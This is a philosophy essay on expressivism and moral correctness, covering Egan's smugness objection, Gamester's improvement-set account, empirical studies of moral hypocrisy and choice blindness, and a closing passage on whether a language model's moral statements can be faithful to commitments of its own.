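1. There is no kind of moral error to which other people are open but against which Ana has a guarantee in advance of any evidence.
2. Other people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken. Caligula's belief that he ought to torture people is stable, and it is false.
3. On Blackburn's account, Ana's belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to abandon it.
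4. If her belief is stable, no improvement would lead her to abandon it.
5. So Ana's stable beliefs can't be mistaken, and she can know this without examining any of them.

The last line gives Ana a guarantee that Caligula lacks, which contradicts the first line. Egan criticises this in Blackburn's own words as "unpardonably smug". Ridge adds that it is barely coherent, because if Ben is an expressivist too, he can correctly infer that he has the same special guarantee.

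Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that a person would consider improvements. If Ana were dogmatic, she might see no value in visiting a farm, so her belief could be stable even though a real improvement would overturn it. Blackburn accepts only that a belief is true if it would survive every real improvement. This blocks the argument as stated, but Sebastian Köhler thinks it misses the point. Blackburn still hasn't described a state of mind that Ana could be in when she thinks, "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken." She would have to believe that no change she considers an improvement would dislodge her belief, while also approving of some change that she thinks might dislodge it.

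James Lenman imagines a community of clever aliens in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are horrible by human standards, and says he sees no point in declaring that they are wrong and he is right. Gamester asks what Lenman would say if the aliens came to Earth. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons observe that it is often reasonable to keep a view when an equally competent person disagrees. Perhaps it is, but Ana should still be able to think that the other person could be right, and Egan's complaint was that she can't think this.

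Ridge's own reply depends on the difference between "would" and "could". He is extremely confident that if he dropped his pen it would fall, but he allows that it might not, because he isn't certain that no fairy would hold it up. In the same way, Ana can believe that her view would survive any improvement and still allow that it might not. Ridge says that if she is certain no possible inquiry could change her mind, she is smug, but that this is her fault rather than a flaw in expressivism. Gamester seems right that this reply doesn't remove the asymmetry. Ridge has shown that Ana can think her belief is stable and also that it could be mistaken, but Egan wanted her to be able to think that it could be stable and mistaken at once. In the remote possibility where her belief is mistaken, it isn't stable, just as the pen doesn't fall in the possibility where a fairy holds it up.

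Bex-Priestley accepts Egan's conclusion that, if expressivism is true, none of us can coherently believe that we might be fundamentally mistaken, but he denies that this is a problem for ordinary moral thought. Gamester thinks this is half right. If Ben is less informed and less coherent than Ana, she has a principled reason, beyond the fact that she is Ana, to think that he may be open to an error that she isn't. But if Ben is no worse than Ana by her own standards, a guarantee against error that protected her and not him would be arbitrary. Ben might meet that condition if he were more coherent, Ana were better informed, and she had no view about how to weigh one against the other.

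### Possible courses of inquiry

Gamester's theory starts from what he calls higher-order norms, which are norms about which norms to accept. Blackburn's list of admirable qualities gives some examples. A person's normative outlook includes her judgements about what is right or good and her higher-order norms. One outlook is better than another by her lights if this follows from her higher-order norms together with the non-normative facts. For an expressivist, to inquire is to try to improve one's outlook by one's own lights.

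Higher-order norms are also open to revision. Gamester prefers the model of Neurath's boat, in which a person can assess any norm in the light of others, to a hierarchy of norms. A hierarchy would need norms at the top that no other norms govern, and it would be unclear how anyone could be mistaken about those.

He calls an outlook accessible from Ana's if there is a series of changes leading to it, each of them an improvement by the lights of the outlook that she has at that stage. Her improvement set contains her present outlook and every outlook accessible from it. Some outlooks in the set may be stable points for the judgement that eating meat is wrong. At a stable point Ana makes the judgement, and she also makes it in every outlook accessible from there. There may be stable points for the opposite judgement too, and others at which she never comes to any opinion. (It is also possible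 that she would always be able to change her mind again. Gamester sets this aside to keep things simple, and later treats it as another kind of indeterminacy.)

A set of outlooks favours a judgement if every outlook in the set either is a stable point for that judgement or has one accessible from it. If Ana's improvement set favours a judgement, she can still settle on it wherever her improvements have taken her. On the first version of Gamester's definition, it is determinately correct for Ana to believe that eating meat is wrong if and only if her improvement set favours that judgement, and determinately incorrect if and only if the set favours the judgement that eating meat is not wrong.

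| Where Ana could finally settle | Her belief that eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|
| Only on thinking it wrong | Determinately correct |
| Only on thinking it not wrong | Determinately incorrect |
| On either opinion | Indeterminate |
| On thinking it wrong, or on no opinion | Indeterminate |
| On thinking it not wrong, or on no opinion | Indeterminate |
| Only on no opinion | Indeterminate |

Gamester's reason for the last four rows is that inquiry would otherwise be pointless. If Ana could end up with either opinion, she might as well settle this question by tossing a coin. People who inquire usually assume that there is a definite answer and that inquiry can lead to it.

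Some moral questions have no definite answer. It is normally permissible to tap someone on the shoulder to get their attention, and impermissible to punch them. Between a tap and a punch are pushes of every strength, and no further information would reveal exactly how hard is too hard. The boundaries of this middle range are also blurred. It may be certain that a push is not fine, but unclear whether it is hard enough to be clearly wrong. Inquiry about that push could reasonably settle on "wrong" or on no opinion, but never on "fine", which is the pattern in the fourth row. In a later paper, *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, Gamester argues that borderline cases are a problem for expressivists in their own right, because expressivists struggle to say how the status of a borderline moral sentence differs from that of a clear one. His solution again appeals to the way such questions resist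 inquiry.

### The reader, the visitor and the shepherd

To illustrate the definition, suppose Ana values being informed, and only two outlooks are better than hers by her own standards. The first belongs to a reader who has studied the biology and economics of farming, still thinks eating meat is wrong, and sees no way of improving further. The second belongs to a visitor who has toured forty farms, concluded that eating meat is not wrong, and come to value sensitivity. By the visitor's standards, the one further improvement is to become a shepherd. The shepherd has spent a winter with a flock, thinks eating meat is wrong, and is content with that outlook.

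If Ana becomes a visitor, she will give up her belief for a time. Her belief is mistaken on Egan's version of Blackburn's proposal, because some improvement would lead her to abandon it. This seems too harsh, since she would later take it up again for good. Her belief is correct on Gamester's definition, because every route leads, or can still lead, to an outlook in which she is settled on it.

Suppose the visitor could also improve by becoming a farmer who raises cattle kindly, kills them painlessly and is permanently convinced that this is all right. Ana could then settle on either opinion, so the question would be indeterminate. One more outlook is enough to change the verdict, and a real person's improvement set must contain an enormous number of them, too many for Ana to survey. She will therefore rarely be able to use the standard to check a judgement, though this is no objection to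 it as an account of what correctness is.

The definition is also more demanding than Blackburn's talk of changing one's mind suggests. An outlook is accessible to Ana if it is better than hers by her own standards, whether or not anything she learned would lead her to it. If Ben is more informed, more sensitive and more coherent than Ana, and these are the qualities she cares about, then his outlook is in her improvement set, even if nothing she has read points towards it. For her belief to be correct, there must always be an improvement on Ben's outlook that leads to her view on this point.

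### Making room for Ben

The standard so far refers only to Ana's improvement set, so Egan's objection still applies. If her set supports the judgement that eating meat is wrong and Ben's supports the opposite, then improvement can lead Ana, but not Ben, to the right answer.

Gamester removes the asymmetry by combining the two sets. The combined set favours a judgement only if Ana's set and Ben's set both do. If the two sets favour opposite judgements, it is indeterminate whether eating meat is wrong, and neither Ana nor Ben has an advantage.

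Combining Ana's improvement set with everyone's would let Caligula's opinions make the wrongness of torture indeterminate, so Gamester wants to include only reasonable outlooks. He thinks an outlook is reasonable if, by his own standards, it is no worse than his. But he recognises that he could be wrong, since which outlooks are reasonable is a normative question, so he leaves it to inquiry. In the final version, the relevant outlooks are those that Ana's improvement set favours judging reasonable. The improvement sets of all these outlooks are combined, and a judgement is determinately correct if the combined set favours it. Caligula's opinions don't count, because presumably no amount of improvement by her own standards would lead Ana to think him reasonable.

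To show that this is still smug, a critic would have to find a reasonable outlook that Ana's inquiry would never lead her to recognise as reasonable. But Gamester points out that any good argument that the outlook is reasonable is one Ana ought to accept, and so a reason to think that inquiry would lead her to accept it. This reply assumes that Ana's higher-order norms allow her to respond to good arguments, and Caligula's norms may not allow him to do so.

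The new difficulty is that many moral questions may turn out to be indeterminate, since reasonable people disagree about abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty as well as about meat. Gamester answers that ordinary disagreement isn't enough to make a question indeterminate. Ben's disagreement would do so only if there were some reasonable outlook from which no further series of improvements could bring him round, and that requires much more than his being stubborn or having good arguments. Gamester suspects that the belief that eating meat is permissible always depends on some lack of information, sensitivity or coherence. He says he would be less confident that his own view was determinately correct if he thought a reasonable person could hold that belief without any such failing.

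This accurately describes what it is like to hold a moral view, but it oddly makes Ana's confidence that eating meat is wrong depend on a prediction about people like Ben. If the prediction failed, she would have to concede that the matter was indeterminate, even though what she knew about cows had not changed. A realist would say that she had only discovered how deep the disagreement goes.

### Whose improvements?

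This standard is factual, even though "improvement" is an evaluative word. Gamester defines improvement as what is better by Ana's lights, and he says that this follows from her norms and the non-normative facts. A claim about improvement is therefore as factual as the claim that a verdict follows from her principles about meat, and someone who shared none of her norms could in principle work it out. The final version of the standard is also factual. Although it is a normative question whether Ben is reasonable, it is not a normative question whether Ana's improvement set favours the judgement that he is.

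This works only if the norms refer to non-normative features. Calling someone "sensitive" or "mature" may already be a way of praising them, in which case no neutral observer could say how mature Ana is. Gamester acknowledges the problem and assumes that each such word stands in for some feature that one can describe without evaluating it. The assumption is fairly plausible for information, since it is simply a fact that I have read more about farming than my neighbour, but it is less plausible for maturity.

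Even with that assumption, the verdict is about Ana's outlook. When Ben asks what it is correct to believe, he starts from his own norms. Suppose that Ana's inquiry would favour the judgement that eating meat is wrong and lead her to regard Ben's outlook as unreasonable, and that Ben's inquiry would do the reverse. Each can do both calculations, and they can agree that Ben's belief is incorrect by Ana's calculation and correct by his own. They would still disagree about which calculation to go by, even with all the facts known. Gamester calls it a live option for an expressivist to say that judgements are correct only relative to an outlook, but he doesn't pursue it. That would make Ana and Ben each correct relative to their own outlook, and they were already in that position when they reasoned from different principles.

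The same goes for Caligula. Ana's grounds for excluding him are her own, and if he did the calculation from his norms, he might well find that his belief about torture is determinately correct.

One could avoid this by counting only real improvements, as Blackburn did in his reply to Egan, which would make the standard the same for everybody. But for an expressivist, saying that sensitivity really improves an outlook expresses approval of sensitivity, so the standard would no longer be factual. There may be a fact about what Ana would think after a year on a sheep farm, but no further fact, of the kind all sides accept, that the year would have improved her.

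Björnsson's *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions* describes how expressivists can accept this. To call something correct is to say that it conforms to a relevant standard, and the standard varies with the thing, so a chess move must obey the rules while a map must match the terrain. For moral judgements, an expressivist can say that the relevant standards are those that fundamentally govern our acts of judgement and so determine which attitudes we finally accept. Which standards govern Ana's judgement is a psychological matter. But on this view, when she calls Ben incorrect, she is holding him to those standards too, not reporting a fact about herself. Björnsson suggests that people apply their standards to others because moral talk serves to coordinate attitudes, which it could hardly do if everyone had a private standard.

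### Settled, reasonable and wrong

A realist will object that none of this is enough for correctness. Even if Ana, Ben and every reasonable person could settle only on the view that eating meat is not wrong, it might still be wrong, because people might have a blind spot that no amount of information or imagination would remove.

Gamester's first answer is that an expressivist can understand this possibility by supposing that expressivism is false. If there were independent moral facts, nothing would ensure that inquiry led to them. The expressivist thinks there are no such facts, but she can accept what would follow if there were. This explains why the possibility seems coherent. The answer won't satisfy Ana if she is convinced of expressivism and still feels that everyone could be wrong about animals.

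His other answer is that, if expressivism is true, we have no reason to allow for the possibility. Someone who took it seriously would have to think that her best efforts to find out what is right might lead her permanently astray, so she would have little reason to try. The realist may reply that a possibility can be discouraging and still coherent. Nobody can rule out being a brain in a vat, and people still rely on their senses. But we can describe what would make our beliefs false if we were brains in vats. When Ana tries to describe what would make everyone wrong about meat, she can mention the suffering of animals, which reasonable people have by assumption already taken into account, or she can repeat that eating meat is wrong. Realists think that calling it wrong describes something further. Some of them add that we detect it through a faculty of intuition, but Gamester thinks such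 a faculty is too dubious to give them any advantage.

Gamester also denies that his account makes wrongness depend on anyone's attitudes. If eating meat is wrong, he says, its effect on animals and the environment makes it wrong, not the stability of a judgement. Yet he accepts that it is determinately correct to believe something if and only if it is determinately so. It follows that eating meat is determinately wrong just when the combined improvement set favours thinking so. This is a milder form of the coincidence that Suikkanen complained about, now a match between what is wrong and what improved people would think wrong, and effects on animals don't explain it. The most likely explanation is that Ana has to trust her own inquiry to continue it, so when she accepts the match she is making a practical commitment rather than reporting a discovery.

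Bex-Priestley thinks the dispute also yields a solution to the problem of creeping minimalism. A realist can say, "My most settled moral belief, the one that would survive every improvement I could recognise, might still be false." If Bex-Priestley is right, an expressivist can't sincerely say this. He concludes that Blackburn's programme fails in its original form, and that expressivism and realism differ after all in what they allow an ordinary person to doubt.

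## People whose conduct departs from their moral judgements

Checking a moral judgement against a person's commitments requires finding out what those commitments are. What the person says and what she does are both evidence. Suppose Ana says that eating meat is wrong, then orders lamb. Ben concludes that her order shows what she really thinks.

But there are at least five possible explanations of what he saw, and only some of them support him.

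| Explanation | Ana's view on Friday | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | She doesn't think eating meat is wrong, and knows it | She eats meat whenever her in-laws are away |
| Self-ignorance | She doesn't think it is wrong, but believes she does | A record of her meals surprises her, and she feels no guilt about it |
| Weakness of will | She thinks it is wrong | She regrets the lamb and tries to avoid the next temptation |
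| A competing commitment | She thinks it is wrong, but that something else matters more | She lapses only as a guest, and calmly defends it afterwards |
| A change of mind | She used to think it was wrong | She stops condemning meat, even when condemning it would please people |

Ana's behaviour at one dinner can't distinguish between these possibilities. Most of the useful evidence comes from what she does when circumstances change, such as who is watching or how hard it is for her to abstain.

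Ben shouldn't dismiss insincerity just because people despise hypocrites. *When Hypocrisy is Rewarded* reports five studies, with 3,080 participants, about people who had to take a position on lying. Observers trusted these people more, and thought better of their characters, if they said lying is never okay and then lied than if they said it is sometimes okay and acted accordingly. So Ana could gain from sounding stricter than she is.

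Weakness of will has puzzled philosophers more than the other explanations, because it is hard to see how anyone could freely choose what she judges to be worse. Donald Davidson set out the difficulty in 1970. If Ana judges that ordering the lentils would be better, it seems that she must want to order them more, and so will order them if she is free to. His solution was that she judges the lentils better in light of all the reasons she has considered, but doesn't go on to judge them better outright. Only the outright judgement has to agree with what she does. Richard Holton thinks that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. Ana might resolve at seven o'clock to have the lentils, then smell the kitchen at half past and decide that one lamb chop would be fine. On this account weakness of will can itself involve a change of mind, though Ana abandons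 her resolution and not necessarily her view of meat.

### How much a judgement has to move someone

Ben is assuming that if Ana really thought eating meat was wrong, she wouldn't do it. A more careful version is motivational internalism, the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the apparently close link between sincere moral claims and motivation as one of the two main reasons early expressivists held their view. Stevenson called this link the "magnetism" of ethical claims. Many philosophers think that attitudes such as disapproval motivate people but beliefs alone don't, so if moral judgements do motivate people, they look more like attitudes.

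Hengst (2022), in *Expressing Moral Belief*, turns this argument against expressivists. If motivation always requires a belief as well as a desire, and moral judgements motivate by themselves, then moral judgements can't be only desires either. Hengst leaves open whether expressivists can solve the problem. The problem seems less serious if internalists claim only that a moral judgement motivates with the help of ordinary factual beliefs, such as Ana's belief that the dish in front of her is lamb.

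The better-known objection to internalism is the amoralist. Suppose Ana's uncle agrees that cheating on one's taxes is wrong. He can explain why, and he recognises new kinds of tax fraud as wrong without help. But he doesn't care, and he feels no reluctance to cheat on his own return. David Brink argued that such a person is conceivable, in which case judging something wrong doesn't guarantee motivation. Hare's reply about weak-willed people can also be applied here, by saying that the uncle uses "wrong" in a weakened sense, to mean what other people call wrong. But this is hard to maintain if he can argue with an accountant about whether a difficult case is wrong.

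Another response is to weaken internalism. Michael Smith holds that a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for people with severe depression, who may still think they ought to visit a friend but feel no inclination to get up. It might also allow for the uncle, if he is irrational in some way.

An expressivist could accept the weaker version by saying that moral judgements are states that normally motivate. This makes internalism easier to believe but less useful to Ben. If a moral judgement had to override every other desire, Ana's ordering the lamb would prove that she hadn't made one. If it only has to provide some motivation, she could have made one and still ordered the lamb, perhaps after hesitating. And if it motivates only in normal conditions, even ordering without hesitation wouldn't show that she hadn't made one.

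### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

In his 1990 book, Gibbard gives a further reason not to infer people's commitments directly from their behaviour. He distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip, and illustrates this with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. In the best-known version, Milgram recruited 40 men for what he said was a study of learning. He told each of them to give another man what the participant believed were electric shocks for wrong answers, rising to 450 volts, and 26 continued to the maximum. Many sweated, trembled and protested, but continued when the experimenter told them to.

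Most people, on calm reflection, think that nobody should torture a stranger because a scientist asks them to. Gibbard assumes that Milgram's subjects thought so too. On his account, they accepted norms of cooperation and norms against hurting people, and accepted that the norms against hurting people mattered more in this situation. But they were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperativeness, which influenced them more strongly than their considered view did. An observer who inferred commitments from behaviour alone would have to conclude that the 26 men who obeyed approved of giving strangers electric shocks when asked, and could not explain why they trembled.

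A person in the grip of a norm is motivated by it but may not endorse it. Accepting a norm, for Gibbard, has more to do with language. It is roughly a disposition to avow the norm in free discussion, where people press one another to be consistent. Such discussion also tends to influence what they do. Suppose Ana's boss is paying for dinner and has recommended the lamb. Ana may find it almost impossible to ask for lentils, even though she thinks before the meal that she should and afterwards that she should have.

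The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher read Milgram's experiment differently from Gibbard. They have argued that people continued with the shocks because they identified with the experiment's scientific aims and thought they were contributing to something worthwhile. On that reading, the subjects had a competing commitment. Their distress fits either account, since it is unpleasant to sacrifice one thing that matters for another.

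Gibbard's distinction also creates a difficulty for the faithfulness standard. If accepting a norm consists largely in being disposed to avow it in free discussion, then what Ana says in free discussion can hardly misrepresent what she accepts. What she eats for dinner would not show her avowals to be inaccurate, but only because they would be accurate almost by definition. People can be ignorant of their own commitments only if a commitment includes more than a readiness to avow it.

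### What ethics professors eat

Eric Schwitzgebel describes someone much like Ana in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013). An ethicist reads Peter Singer's case against eating meat, then the objections and replies, and concludes that eating factory-farmed meat is bad. She teaches the argument and endorses it privately as well as in class, but she doesn't change her diet.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, sent a questionnaire to 980 professors at universities in five American states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Respondents rated various kinds of conduct from 1 ("very morally bad") to 9 ("very morally good") before answering questions about their own conduct. The online version had no back button, so respondents could not change their rating of eating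 the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork, after being asked about the previous night's dinner.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate meat at last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Ate no meat at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Ate it at last evening meal, among those who rated it bad | 27% | 28% | 23% |
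| Ate it at last evening meal, among those who did not | 52% | 37% | 51% |

In the first two rows, the ethicists were three times as likely as the non-philosophers to condemn eating meat and not much less likely to have eaten it the evening before. This doesn't establish widespread hypocrisy, because by these figures more than half of the ethicists who had eaten meat that evening had not condemned it. The fourth row is more informative about people like Ana. About a quarter of the ethicists who rated eating meat as bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with about half of the other ethicists. The judgement seems to go with a real, though far from complete, difference in conduct.

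Even that quarter weren't necessarily acting against their judgement. They had condemned *regularly* eating meat, which is consistent with eating it occasionally, and people can call something "somewhat bad" without thinking it is wrong. None of the twelve respondents who gave it the worst possible rating had eaten meat the evening before. Still, some people must have departed from their stated view. Of the female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81% rated eating meat as bad and 38% had eaten it at their last evening meal, so at least roughly a fifth had done both.

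Schwitzgebel and Rust also found signs that people misdescribed their own conduct. Of those who said they ate meat once a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, when the figure should have been no more than 14%. As a more direct test, the researchers sent the professors three emails that appeared to come from students. Of 122 respondents who claimed to answer every student email, and who had certainly been sent all three at a working address, only 31% answered all of them. (Some later explained that by "student" they had meant a student whose name they recognised.) Professors who thought it bad to neglect students' emails answered 63% of the messages, and those who didn't think so answered 61%. Yet the worse they thought it was, the more emails they claimed to answer. Their moral views predicted what they said about their conduct better than what they did, as one would expect if they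 were either ignorant of their own conduct or insincere.

A match between judgement and conduct doesn't show that the judgement guides the conduct. Ethicists voted no more often than other professors, but their views on whether voting is good were more closely related to whether they voted. According to Schwitzgebel and Rust, the simplest interpretation is that reflection had brought the ethicists' opinions into line with their habits without changing how they behaved. If Ana kept ordering lamb and so came to think that eating meat was fine, her judgement would match her conduct without guiding it.

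Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported behaving accordingly. The general result has therefore held up better than the result about meat. Both studies relied on professors' own reports of what they ate.

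### Tossing a coin and winning

*In a Very Different Voice* (Daniel Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies that gave people a chance to break a rule they had just endorsed. Each of the 80 participants, all female undergraduates, was asked to divide a pleasant task and a dull one between herself and a stranger. In the first study, 16 of 20 gave themselves the pleasant task.

Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that earlier volunteers had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance at the pleasant task, then left them alone with a coin they could toss. Half tossed it. Among both those who did and those who didn't, 90% ended up with the pleasant task. If ten people toss a fair coin, nine or more will win only about once in a hundred times, so some of the participants who tossed the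 coin evidently ignored the result. But those who had tossed it rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who hadn't.

People who won the toss honestly might have raised the first average. Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for this explanation in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*. They secretly watched the tosses to identify the cheats. Sie reports that the cheats rated themselves at 5.56, while people who took the pleasant task without tossing rated themselves at 3.89. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* uses a more recent version of the task that needs no secret observation. The computer's supposedly random draw always gives the chooser the maths problems, so anyone who uses the draw and then reports getting the picture game has cheated.

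The results so far look like insincerity, or at least a wish to seem fair without giving anything up. But the participants may also have been deceiving themselves. *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* tested whether they did this by misreading the coin or by avoiding a comparison between their conduct and their standard. Labelling the two sides of the coin didn't make the outcomes any fairer, which is evidence against misreading. Making participants self-aware did, and according to Sie a mirror on the wall was enough. Any self-deception would then have consisted in avoiding the comparison.

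Other evidence suggests that people knew they were being unfair. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies with 256 participants in a game in which one person decides how to share money with another. Participants were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who had deceived herself about her own fairness would have no reason to insist on being able to fudge it.

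Batson and Thompson's *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* adds another possibility, "overpowered integrity", in which people intend to be moral but give up when they see what they would have to sacrifice. This is much closer to weakness of will. In the experiment behind it, which Sie describes, participants could ask the experimenter to toss the coin for them. Of those who chose to use a coin, 80% did so. They probably meant to accept the result, since a person who only wanted to look fair would prefer to toss the coin herself, in private. When the dull task also brought electric shocks for poor performance, the figure fell to 25%, and half of the participants simply gave themselves the pleasant task.

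Sie doubts that the participants had broken a principle of their own. In one of her examples, two people kneel at the same moment to help a stranger with spilled groceries, and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground. It would be awkward for either to grab it. But if one arrives first and sees it alone, hardly anyone thinks she has to offer the latecomer an equal chance. Batson's participants had never met the other person and had been put in charge of the decision, so they may have regarded a coin toss as admirable but not required. Sie suggests that people asked for "the moral thing to do" tend to describe an ideal.

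Another part of the 1999 experiments gives her doubt some support. When participants sat near a mirror but nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand, four of them said afterwards that the most moral choice was to take the pleasant task themselves. Batson thought they had adjusted their standard to excuse what they had done, whereas Sie thinks they may have been giving a more honest account of the standard they had all along. Their answers fit both interpretations. It would have helped to ask them, before they had anything to excuse, what a stranger in their position ought to do.

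Ana's words are open to the same doubt. If by "eating meat is wrong" she means that a better person wouldn't do it, she fell short of an ideal on Friday but did nothing she plans to feel guilty about.

### Defending an answer one didn't give

The studies so far have taken stated moral views more or less as given. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested how firmly people hold them. They had 160 people in a Swedish park rate their agreement with twelve statements on a nine-point scale. Some participants rated general principles and others rated statements on topical issues, such as whether large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper bearing some of the statements stuck, by design, to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed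 versions underneath. A person who had strongly agreed that surveillance ought to be forbidden now saw her mark next to the statement that it ought to be permitted.

The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers agreed that 53% of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

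The reversals that people failed to notice had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, which suggests that they were not simply indifferent to the questions. People noticed reversals more often when their original answer was extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme answers. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than others. Politically active participants were more likely to notice reversals on topical issues than on general principles.

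Some participants may have noticed the trick but been too polite to say so, a little like Milgram's participants. The researchers tried to guard against this by saying that they had no agenda and wouldn't judge anyone's opinions. Participants could also easily correct an answer by claiming to have ticked the wrong box, and many did. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and counted anyone who then said they had been suspicious as having noticed it.

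Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated this effect, known as choice blindness, in various domains, and that people sometimes come to prefer the option they were tricked into defending. The same could happen with a moral view. If someone had tricked Ana into defending eating meat on Thursday, she might have ordered the lamb on Friday in line with her latest opinion, and it would be hard to say whether she had changed her mind or had never fully made it up.

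Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that reversible attitudes aren't real, since half of Swedes would then have no opinions about the most prominent current moral issues. They are equally reluctant to blame the rating scale. Perhaps people have real leanings on such questions that are easy to overturn. But a commitment is defined as a *lasting* practical attitude, so an opinion that a strip of paper can reverse in ten minutes may be sincere without being a commitment.

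### Half a commitment

The dispositional account of belief, which Schwitzgebel has defended since 2002, helps to describe such cases. On this account, to believe something is to have most of a familiar cluster of dispositions to act, think and feel. A person who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, goes to the fridge when she wants beer, and is surprised if there is none. Usually these dispositions occur together. Schwitzgebel thinks that when they don't, there may be no simple answer to whether the person has the belief. His best-known example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but who is always slightly surprised when a black student makes a clever remark.

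Hengst applies this to expressivism by combining Schwitzgebel's account with Sebastian Köhler's theory that what makes a state a belief is the role it plays in someone's thinking. According to Hengst, to hold a moral belief is to be disposed to be in a certain desire-like state. As a toy example, "Murder is wrong" expresses a disposition to favour blaming people for murder. Because it is a disposition, a person can have it while asleep or distracted, and something can prevent it from showing itself on a given occasion.

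Suppose Ana argues against meat with conviction, votes for animal welfare laws and feels sick when she passes a slaughterhouse. She also orders lamb most Fridays, enjoys it and feels no guilt. She has about half of the cluster, so the faithfulness standard may give no definite answer about her judgement that eating meat is wrong. One could say more precisely, for instance, that she is committed to political action against animal farming but not to avoiding meat herself, a distinction that "Eating meat is wrong" does not make.

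The standard would remain factual in such a case. Everyone could agree about what Ana is disposed to do and feel, and also agree that these facts don't yield a verdict. It would be more troubling if people disagreed about how much each disposition should count. Suppose Ben thinks that what someone eats matters most, while Ana thinks that what she can defend in argument matters most. No further fact about her psychology will settle this, and if they argue about which disposition *ought* to matter most, they are having another evaluative dispute.

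### When the lamb refutes her

Ben accused Ana of not really thinking that eating meat is wrong. He would have good evidence for this if she ate meat as often as people who see nothing wrong with it, did so even when abstaining was easy, and felt nothing afterwards. Her willingness to condemn other people would do little to weaken his case. Gibbard thinks her judgement partly involves resenting Ben for his steak, but that is the easiest part for her. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes 61 people who could earn money by letting someone else receive electric shocks. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was for another person to make the same choices. Participants commonly blamed others for choices they had made themselves.

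Better evidence would come from what Ana does before she is tempted, when it requires some sacrifice and she has nobody to impress. Most of Batson's coin users asked the experimenter to make the toss, and so gave up their chance to cheat. Ana might similarly choose a restaurant that serves no meat, or ask Ben to order for her. If she does such things and still has lamb on some Fridays, her avowal is true and she has failed to live up to it. The failure is in her conduct, so her judgement still meets the faithfulness standard. It would also meet the standard if she ate the lamb because she thought it mattered more not to offend her host.

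If the evidence supports Ben, Ana's avowal is false, because she is either lying or wrong about herself. It doesn't follow that she has made an incorrect moral judgement. For an expressivist, if she lacks the commitment, she hasn't made the judgement at all, though she may believe that she has. Her conduct can therefore show that she doesn't make the judgement, or that she hasn't lived up to it, but in neither case has Ben found a moral judgement she really makes that misrepresents her commitments. Such a judgement is most likely to be found where someone is only partly committed, and there the standard may not settle whether it is correct.

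## What could count as a language model's moral commitments

Ana has commitments of some kind, even if it is hard to say what they are. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong, and it replies, "I think factory farming is wrong." To apply the faithfulness standard, we would compare this reply with the chatbot's own commitments, but it isn't obvious that a chatbot has any, or where to look for them.

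A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how such models are trained in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Engineers first have the model predict how existing texts continue, and adjust its internal numbers to make the predictions more accurate. After this stage it will probably continue "Stealing from your grandmother is" with "wrong", because people write things like that. Then people or other AI systems rate its responses, and engineers adjust the model further to make highly rated responses more likely. Some developers also write down the principles and character they want the model to have, and train it towards them.

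There are at least five views about what Ana's chatbot could be faithful to.

| Where its commitments lie | The reply is faithful if | Evidence against its faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | It can't be faithful or unfaithful | None is possible |
| In the character that training gives it | That character disapproves of factory farming | The reply is out of character |
| In its stable dispositions | It condemns factory farming, and acts accordingly, in many different contexts | Its verdict changes with the wording or the user |
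| In its internal representations | A state that guides its behaviour represents factory farming as wrong | The state is missing, or points the other way |
| In its developer's written specification | The document supports the reply | The document implies the opposite, or requires neutrality |

### Other people's attitudes

Dogkas defends the first view in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* (2026). He thinks a model's moral sentences express a statistical average of the human attitudes in its training text rather than attitudes of its own, because a machine has no feelings and no capacity for personal commitment. On this view, the chatbot's "I think" is misleading, and its reply is more like the result of an opinion poll. One could still check whether the reply reports those human attitudes accurately, but that would not test whether it is faithful to the chatbot's own commitments.

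The second stage of training makes the average a doubtful candidate even for this. If raters prefer cautious answers about meat, the chatbot will give cautious answers, whatever the average view in the training text. Dogkas himself says that this stage penalises unusual answers and favours a consensus fixed in advance.

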